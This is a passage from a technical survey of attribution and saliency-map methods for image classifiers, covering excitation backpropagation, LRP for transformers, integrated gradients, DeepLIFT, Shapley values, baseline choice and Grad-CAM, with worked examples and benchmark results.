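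*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) adapted this process to convolutional networks by choosing the winners at random. If unit i has just won, the probability that its input j wins next is proportional to the activation of j times the weight between them, or zero if that weight is negative. The attention map shows each unit's overall probability of winning, which excitation backpropagation computes exactly in one backward pass, without sampling.

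In the two-input example, the process moves from the score to h₁ or h₂ with equal probability. From h₁ it can only go to a, because b has a negative weight, and from h₂ it can only go to b. The probabilities of reaching a and b are therefore (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying them by the score of 4 gives (2, 2), the result of the positive-only rule. Excitation backpropagation usually stops at an intermediate layer and adds up the feature maps there, partly because pixel values may be negative after preprocessing, which would make the probability formula invalid.

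Leaving out negative weights makes it harder to distinguish classes. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore construct an imaginary "non-elephant" unit by reversing the signs of the elephant unit's weights, and subtract its map from the first one. The resulting contrastive map keeps only the positive differences. Researchers who later randomised parts of a network found a related problem, that maps from positive-only rules barely depend on the later layers.

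Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. In the "pointing game", a map succeeds if its highest value lies on an object of the named class or within 15 pixels of one. The table gives the results for difficult PASCAL VOC images, in which the object is small and another class is present. In a second test, the researchers drew a box around the strongest part of each map for ImageNet photographs and compared the box with the main object.

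| Method | Pointing accuracy | Box error |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 42.6% | – |
| LRP | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Gradient | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 60.4% | 38.7% |
| Contrastive version | 72.3% | 57.0% |

The contrastive version was best at pointing to objects but poor at drawing boxes around them, since it often marks only an object's most distinctive part. Like other localisation tests, these two don't measure faithfulness. In one apparent failure, the map for "sink" marked the tap, but this may be a correct explanation if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps.

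### What changes in a transformer

Many newer image classifiers are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often in a 14 × 14 grid, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token often collects the information for the final score. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of values derived from all the tokens. The network also calculates these attention weights from the tokens, so they vary from image to image. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Residual connections then add the layer's input to its output, and normalisation layers rescale the tokens.

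Attention weights already resemble relevance, since they are never negative and add up to one. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines them across layers. For each layer, it averages the heads' attention matrices, then averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers.

Suppose that in each of two layers the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to itself and 0.4 to a patch that attends only to itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.8 and 0.2. Information from the patch can reach the class token in the second layer, with weight 0.2, or in the first, with weight 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the patch's rollout value is 0.36. This calculation uses neither the class score nor the value vectors that attention averages. The map is therefore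 the same for every class, and a patch can rank highly even if it lowers the score.

Researchers first applied LRP to parts of a transformer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to measure the relevance of individual attention heads but did not propagate relevance back to the input. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined LRP with rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight and sets negative products to zero. It then averages over the heads and combines the layers as rollout does. The resulting map depends on the class, but it shows only positive evidence, and its values do not generally add up to the class score.

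AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, passes relevance back through the attention layers to the input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that computes gradient times input with modified backward rules in a single backward pass. Plain gradient times input does not conserve relevance in a transformer.

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. Gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so it counts the product twice. AttnLRP splits the product equally, assigning 1 to each.

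Normalisation has the opposite effect. Suppose a layer divides the inputs (3, 4) by their length, 5, and the score is the first output, 0.6. Doubling both inputs would not change this score. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying it by the inputs gives (0.384, −0.384), which adds up to zero instead of 0.6. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, which gives (0.6, 0) and restores the total.

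The second input affected the score by increasing the divisor, so conservation does not prove that this treatment is right. In 2016, Binder and colleagues compared two ways of handling a similar division in convolutional networks that divided each unit by the activity of its neighbours. One ignored the division, and the other used a Taylor expansion that also gives relevance to the neighbours. With ε = 1 or 0.01, the expansion gave clearly better maps in their pixel-replacement test.

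### Newer methods and their results

Attention alone does not depend on the order of the tokens, so many transformers add a positional encoding to each token to indicate where its patch was. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP should include the relevance that reaches these encodings. In the paper's perturbation tests, maps made only from this positional relevance did about as well as AttnLRP. They also tended to cover whole objects, while AttnLRP marked scattered patches. This suggests that AttnLRP maps can miss part of what the network uses, though covering a whole object is only evidence that a map is plausible.

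*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid writing new rules for every architecture. It assigns rules to the basic operations in the graph that machine learning software records to compute gradients. It can then follow this graph backward however the operations are arranged.

Recent comparisons support using more than the attention weights. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed the 196 patches of ImageNet photographs one at a time, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The difference between the areas under the two score curves was 0.27 for attention rollout and 0.34 for LRP. Two methods that combine attention with gradients did better, AGCAM with 0.37 and the paper's own BiCAM with 0.38. On a two-class test with PASCAL VOC images, rollout scored 0.15 and LRP scored 0.40.

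In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) tested AttnLRP on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. In one test, they removed pixels from least to most relevant and measured the area under the class-probability curve. In the other, they kept only the most relevant 10 per cent of pixels, filled in the rest with estimates and recorded the class probability. Higher values are better in both tests, and each pair of numbers gives ViT-B/16 first.

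| Method | Area under the removal curve | Probability with 10% of pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 41.7 / 28.3 | 27.5% / 29.4% |
| AttnLRP | 54.8 / 46.1 | 54.8% / 50.6% |
| DAVE | 61.9 / 62.1 | 56.4% / 58.9% |
| SEAMS | 68.1 / 71.6 | 74.2% / 76.3% |

The difference between the first two rows shows how much the modified backward rules matter in a transformer. DAVE, also from 2026, breaks down the transformer's gradient in another way. SEAMS, Trędowicz and colleagues' own method, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output, so its goal closely matches what these tests measure. The results vary greatly between images, with standard deviations above 20 points for AttnLRP in both tests.

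Transformers that process the image at several resolutions pose a further problem. According to *HiLRP* (2026), earlier propagation methods either stop at a layer they don't support or fail to preserve the total relevance, without warning, when normalisation reduces relevance to zero. HiLRP uses the z⁺ rule where the network reduces the resolution. In its comparison of 14 methods on 10 architectures, no earlier method was reliable across all families of vision transformers.

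## Comparing the image with a baseline: integrated gradients and related methods

Gradient maps depend on the gradient at the image, as do LRP maps made with the ε rule for ReLU networks. This gradient can be zero even for an input that determined the score. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoid this problem by comparing the image with a baseline.

### When the score levels off

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem, called saturation, with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

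Removing inputs one at a time can also fail to show that they matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that adds two inputs but never outputs more than 1. If both inputs are 1, both derivatives are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output drops to 0 if both inputs are set to 0.

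Large image classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) blended photographs with a baseline image in varying proportions and ran the blends through Inception V4, a convolutional network. The output for the correct class rose quickly while the photograph was still faint and then hardly changed.

Integrated gradients takes the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x and multiplies it by the difference between the two:

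IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. For the saturated function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, the full change in the output. In the two-input network, each input receives an attribution of 0.5.

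In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. For the saturated function, 5 points give a total of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores and using more points if they don't. Each point requires its own gradient, so a map takes far more computation than a plain gradient map.

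### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms because they did not trust the available tests. If a score falls after someone alters the pixels that a map ranks highest, the map may be right, or the network may simply never have seen such an image. They argue that an attribution method should have these properties, all of which integrated gradients has:

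- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a nonzero attribution. A pixel that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
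- **Symmetry.** If swapping two pixels never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the image and the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the saturated function shows. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that satisfies all the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

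Even a correct uniqueness proof would leave the baseline open, since integrated gradients satisfies the axioms with any baseline.

### DeepLIFT and Shapley values

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also uses a baseline, called the reference input. It runs the network on both the reference and the image and records the difference in each unit's activation. It then divides the difference in the score among the units below, layer by layer, in a single backward pass, so that the shares always add up to the difference.

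For a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the saturated function, x rises from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, so the attribution to x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

Using differences from a baseline also prevents sudden jumps in the attributions. For example, a ReLU might output x − 10 when x is above 10 and zero otherwise. As x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, gradient times input changes the attribution to x from 0 to 10.1 and the attribution to the bias from 0 to −10. With a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both change the attribution to x from 0 to 0.1, the same as the change in the output.

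DeepLIFT does not satisfy implementation invariance. The functions ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) have the same output for every pair of inputs. For the inputs (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Its attributions differ because the two functions compute their output in different steps, which doesn't help someone who only wants to know how the inputs affect the output.

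The second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, approximates Shapley values from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. "Adding" a pixel means changing it from its baseline value to its value in the image.

The methods give different answers when the score is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). For example, the score rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the inputs (1, 3).

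| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line. Shapley values instead depend on what each input adds when the inputs change from 0 to their actual values one at a time. Changing the first input leaves the score the same because the other is still 0, and changing the second raises the score to 1. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

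RevealCancel reaches the same result inside the network, which computes the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂ and outputs zero, as it does at the baseline, so the Rescale rule passes nothing through it. RevealCancel treats the two amounts separately. The +1 would raise the ReLU's output by 1 on its own but has no effect after the −3, so RevealCancel assigns it the average of the two effects, 0.5, and assigns −0.5 to the −3.

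Shrikumar and colleagues consider the one-sided answer misleading because a minimum depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Both answers are complete, and they reflect different ways of moving from the baseline to the image.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for individual pixels. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and adding them in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, therefore blocks out whole groups of pixels when it explains images. One member, DeepSHAP, averages DeepLIFT over several baselines. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the result approximates Shapley values and divides up the difference between the image's score and the average baseline score.

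Computing Shapley values also requires deciding what it means for a pixel to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the missing pixels with baseline values from averaging over the values they are likely to have, given the pixels that remain. The two methods give the same result only if the inputs are statistically independent. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the choice matters for photographs. Replacing pixels can also create mixtures of image and baseline that are unlike anything in the training data.

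Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on handwritten digits by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to turn one digit into another. They chose the pixels that counted most for the original digit and least for the new one. RevealCancel did best. Integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input, so they concluded that saturation is uncommon in this task. A method that solves saturation in theory may therefore not give better maps for a particular network.

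### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline because it contains no objects and its score is close to zero. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and a map that used it as the baseline would show traces of the microscope.

But with a black baseline, black pixels receive no attribution, as with the black camera mentioned earlier. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the animal's black parts. The article discusses several alternative baselines for images.

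| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Use one colour for every pixel | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel as far as possible from its actual value | It still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred | Blur the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel value at random | Pixels that match by chance get little credit |
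| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the image | Pixels that the noise barely changes get little credit |

Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes the artifacts specific to any single one. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this efficiently by drawing a new baseline, and a new point on the line between it and the image, for each gradient it computes. The user then has to choose a distribution of baselines, which matters just as much as choosing a single baseline. For example, if the baselines are drawn from Gaussian noise centred on the image, the average attribution for a linear classifier is zero for every pixel, because the baseline values lie equally often above and below the pixel's actual value. The baselines can also be drawn from the training images, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this often attributes too much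 to irrelevant background.

Experiments have not shown any one baseline to be clearly best. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) compared eleven baselines. On ResNet18, a convolutional network, Gaussian noise did best, but not significantly better than the baselines the paper proposes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve baselines with its own variant of the method and found that their effects on stability depended on the network. Some localisation results also depended on the network. Replacing uniform noise with Gaussian noise reduced a measure of overlap from 0.091 to 0.032 for EVA-02, a vision transformer, but only from 0.166 to 0.158 for ResNet101, a convolutional network.

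*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) bases the choice of baseline on the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another. In its experiments on artificial data, a poorly placed baseline led to gradients that reflected several segments of the boundary, which distorted the attributions. The boundary is much harder to map for a photograph than in a dataset with three features.

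Because a map can't be interpreted without knowing its baseline, Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the baseline along with the map.

### Shifting the pixel values

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* used its two equivalent networks for classifying handwritten digits to show a related problem. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1. The other took values from −1 to 0, and the biases in its first layer were adjusted to cancel out the shift. Every later activation was the same, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps for the two networks.

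For example, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a weight of 2 contributes 1.6 relative to zero. After the shift, its value is −0.2 and its contribution is −0.4. The contribution changes because zero represented black before the shift but represents white afterwards, so the second calculation compares the digit with a white image.

Shifting the baseline along with the image fixes this. If m is the shift, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and the contribution is 1.6 again. In the experiment, a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset shifted with the data, and the maps computed with it didn't change.

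The researchers then added a faint hand-drawn cat to every digit and again adjusted the biases. The cat appeared in the maps with both the zero baseline and the black one. A plain black baseline fails because it lacks the cat, while the network's biases are set for inputs that contain it. By the same arithmetic as before, adding the cat to the baseline as well would restore the original map.

The experiment is therefore a strong argument against always using a fixed baseline such as zero, and a weaker one against integrated gradients itself. The risk is still real, because someone who doesn't know how a network's inputs were prepared may be unable to correct the baseline. None of the shifts affected PatternAttribution, another method tested in the experiment, because it derives its reference from how the pixels vary across the data, and adding a constant doesn't change that.

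### Other paths from the baseline to the image

The path from the baseline to the image does not have to be straight. Any path gives attributions that add up to the same total, but different paths may divide that total differently among the pixels. In the earlier example, where the score is the product of two pixels, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each pixel 0.5. A path that raises the first pixel to 1 before raising the second gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1.

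Several methods choose a path that suits images better than gradually raising the brightness of every pixel:

- Blur integrated gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), starts with a version of the image so blurred that it contains no information and gradually sharpens it.
- *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first. In a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot than the straight line did.
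- *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the image into components by singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, and adds the dominant structures before the details. The paper reports less noise and better scores than existing path methods at almost no extra cost.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows a formal link between averaging over sampled baselines and weighting parts of the path differently. It uses this link to avoid the many network runs that expected gradients needs.

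As with RectGrad, cleaner maps are not evidence of greater faithfulness, because the method was designed to suppress noise. An adaptive path can also violate the linearity axiom. If the path depends on the network's gradients, two networks may have different paths, so adding their attributions need not give the attributions for the summed network.

### What complete and linear methods can fail to reveal

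*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences are not generally safe for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. The first is that a positive attribution means increasing the feature would increase the score, and the second is that an attribution of zero means the feature doesn't matter. For example, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 for the saturated function at x = 2, yet changing x by up to 1 in either direction has no effect.

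Three functions of one input show the general pattern. Each connects the values in the table with straight segments, the last of which continues past x = 1. The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only one input, completeness means the attribution must equal the value at 1 minus the value at 0. A and B therefore get the same attribution, although raising the input increases A and decreases B. A and C behave identically near the input but get different attributions.

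The theorem extends this to many inputs under two main assumptions. First, the baseline must have some weight outside the range of values being asked about. For example, the question might be about small changes to a bright pixel when the baseline is black. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

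Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution can tell two kinds of local behaviour apart more reliably than guessing if it has to work for every model in the set. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attributions are uninformative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by proving that, for a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign in 25 to 50 per cent of cases, and by running experiments on trained networks.

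For images, they trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small pictures. For sampled pixels, they asked whether brightening the pixel would raise the score more than darkening it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the pixel. They found the correct answers by changing the pixel by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. On tabular data with few features, the gradient methods sometimes did much better.

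The image results are thus not specific evidence against complete methods. They also concern individual pixels, while people usually look at larger areas of a heatmap. A map could fail for single pixels and still mark the right region.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that attributions from methods such as integrated gradients reveal how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That is a different claim, and integrated gradients does satisfy the axioms listed above.

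Bilodeau and colleagues identify narrower questions that can be answered reliably. If the model is linear, all the methods they study recover its behaviour. For any model they consider, the gradient gives the effect of a sufficiently small change to one feature. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs and record the outputs, provided there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In one example, they estimate that checking whether ten pixels, such as part of a watermark, affect the output would take about 20,000 runs, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent of real effects found. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method is suited to testing a specific suspicion rather than making a complete map.

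*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, attributions to individual features cannot represent what the function does. The paper also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which in an image could be regions.

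## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation maps assign values to regions instead of single pixels. They trace the class score back only as far as the network's last convolutional layer, whose feature maps may have just 14 × 14 positions. Researchers developed the method to locate objects using a network trained only on image labels.

### Splitting the score over positions

Labelling a photograph "dog" takes much less work than drawing a box around the dog. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) therefore tried to get boxes from a network trained on labels alone. Earlier work had shown that units in convolutional layers act as object detectors even when the network is trained without location labels. Many networks lose the locations in the fully connected layers that follow, where every unit receives input from every position.

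Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. A single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. If f_k(x, y) is the activation of feature map k at position (x, y), w_k is its weight for the class, and Z is the number of positions, the class score is

S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_x,y f_k(x, y).

Both steps are linear, so the order of the sums can be swapped:

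S = (1/Z) Σ_x,y M(x, y), where M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y).

M is the class activation map (CAM). Its average is exactly the class score, because Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero. The table shows an example with two feature maps of 2 × 2 positions.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 (weight 2) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Feature map 2 (weight −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
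| Class activation map | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Dividing the map by four gives each position's share of the score: 2, −0.5, 0 and 1.5.

A class activation map splits a network's class score over image locations, just as the score of a linear classifier with sum-pooled visual words splits over patches. Each feature map corresponds to a visual word, and its weight is the same wherever the pattern occurs. But the network learns its own features, and a unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a much larger and more complex area than a SIFT patch. The class activation map does not show which pixels in that area activated the unit.

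The type of pooling affects what the network learns to detect. With max pooling, one distinctive part of an object is enough for a high score, whereas with average pooling, low activations elsewhere reduce the score. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with each type and found similar classification errors, but average pooling had a lower top-5 localisation error, 43.0 per cent compared with 45.3 per cent for max pooling.

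"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" drew each box around the largest connected area where the class activation map exceeded 20 per cent of its maximum. The localization error on the ImageNet test set was 42.9 per cent, or 37.1 per cent with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes. Gradient maps with GraphCut had an error of 46.4 per cent, and AlexNet, an older network trained on object locations, had an error of 34.2 per cent. Rebuilding a network to produce class activation maps usually lowered its classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

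### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild and retrain the network. Their method uses gradients in place of the final layer's weights:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and compute the derivative of the class score y with respect to every activation A_k(i, j) in it.
2. Average the derivatives over all positions of each feature map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i,j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
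3. Multiply each feature map by its α_k and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k).
5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by interpolation.

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the derivative is w_k/Z at every position, so averaging over positions leaves it unchanged. In the example, the derivatives are 0.5 and −0.25, and step 3 gives 2, −0.5, 0 and 1.5, in the same proportions as before. For such networks, which include standard ResNets and DenseNets, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer equals the class activation map with negative values set to zero, up to a constant factor.

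The table compares errors on the ImageNet validation set for VGG-16, a network with several fully connected layers.

| Map | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-5 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 61.1% | 51.5% | 10.9% |
| Class activation map (rebuilt network) | 57.2% | 45.1% | 12.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 10.9% |

Grad-CAM thus located objects about as well as class activation maps, without the loss of classification accuracy.

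Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Guided Grad-CAM on people. This method multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. They showed 43 online workers maps from photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which one each map depicted. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is clear, but 61 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

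In another study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Most of the effect therefore appeared without Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju and colleagues give better evidence that the maps can be useful. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It was 82 per cent accurate on a test set with a more even gender balance, and the maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses, while keeping the number of images per class the same, raised the accuracy to 90 per cent.

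### When averaging the gradients misleads

If the network does not have global average pooling, the same feature map can raise the class score at one position and lower it at another. Grad-CAM loses this difference by averaging the gradients over all positions, as Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps. This is gradient times input, applied to the activations of a late layer instead of the pixels.

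Suppose a final layer has a separate weight for each position of feature map 1 and ignores feature map 2.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weight | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| HiResCAM | 16 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The score is 16 − 6 = 10, and HiResCAM divides it exactly among the locations. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average weight, 0.5, so it highlights the top right, which has zero weight in the final layer. It also shows the bottom right as evidence for the class, even though that location lowered the score.

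Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only the positions that increased the class score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, using a ResNet variant that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM maps overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, with a mean score of 31.8 per cent compared with 29.1 for HiResCAM. Online workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Because the Grad-CAM maps were more plausible in this case despite being less faithful to the model, Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation.

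The difference could matter in medicine. When one network detected lung abnormalities in chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall, which suggested that the network had relied on those areas, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) examined this problem on a network similar to VGG-16. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine of the last layer's 14 rows to the rest of the network, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of its area, could not affect the output. The network still had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unrestricted version.

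They then combined pairs of photographs of the same kind of animal, with one in the visible area and the other in the blind area. To measure how much of a map lay in the blind area, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values there by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives this ratio as a percentage. The ratio would be 49% for a uniform map.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | Score in the blind area |
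|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of positive gradients | 28.8 |
| Score-CAM | Based on the class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the class score without the feature map | 21.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Based on the feature maps' main component, regardless of class | 51.7 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 |

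Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, yet they scored almost as high as Grad-CAM. These scores therefore come from using one weight for a whole feature map, including the positions that the later layers ignore, rather than from the gradient.

HiResCAM had the opposite problem. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61 per cent of the image, although only the bottom 24 per cent couldn't affect the score. The pixels in between can affect it through units positioned above them, since each unit responds to a wide area. Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies to positions in the last layer, but enlarging the map treats each position as if it represented only the pixels directly beneath it.

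This assumption is less reliable in vision transformers. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note that convolution has locality built in, while attention connects distant patches. A token can therefore contain information from far outside its own patch.

### Resolution, layer choice and missing evidence

When the feature map has 14 × 14 positions and the image is 224 pixels wide, each position represents a square 16 pixels wide. Interpolation hides the squares but adds no detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to train a segmentation network, the network missed thin bicycles, perhaps because the maps were too coarse. Earlier layers have finer feature maps, but their units respond to local patterns, and the maps for "tiger cat" got progressively worse at earlier layers. The user has to choose a layer, and different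 layers give different maps of the same decision.

Removing the ReLU from step 4 increased the top-1 localisation error from 59.7 to 75.0 per cent in a single-crop test. The ReLU helps to find objects, but it also removes evidence against the class from the map. In the first example, the positive shares add up to 3.5 instead of 3, so the map is no longer complete. A Grad-CAM map cannot show, as the visual-word maps did, that the hull of a boat counts against "boat". Selvaraju and colleagues suggest a second map with the sign of the gradients reversed, which marks the regions that lower the score.

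As with the visual-word maps, scaling each map to its own maximum hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog that left the network more than 99.99 per cent confident it showed an airliner. The maps for the cat and the dog still marked the right animals, although the network now gave both classes a probability of almost zero. The researchers present this as robustness, but it also means a viewer could not tell from the maps that the network had misclassified the photograph.

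### Later variants and recent results

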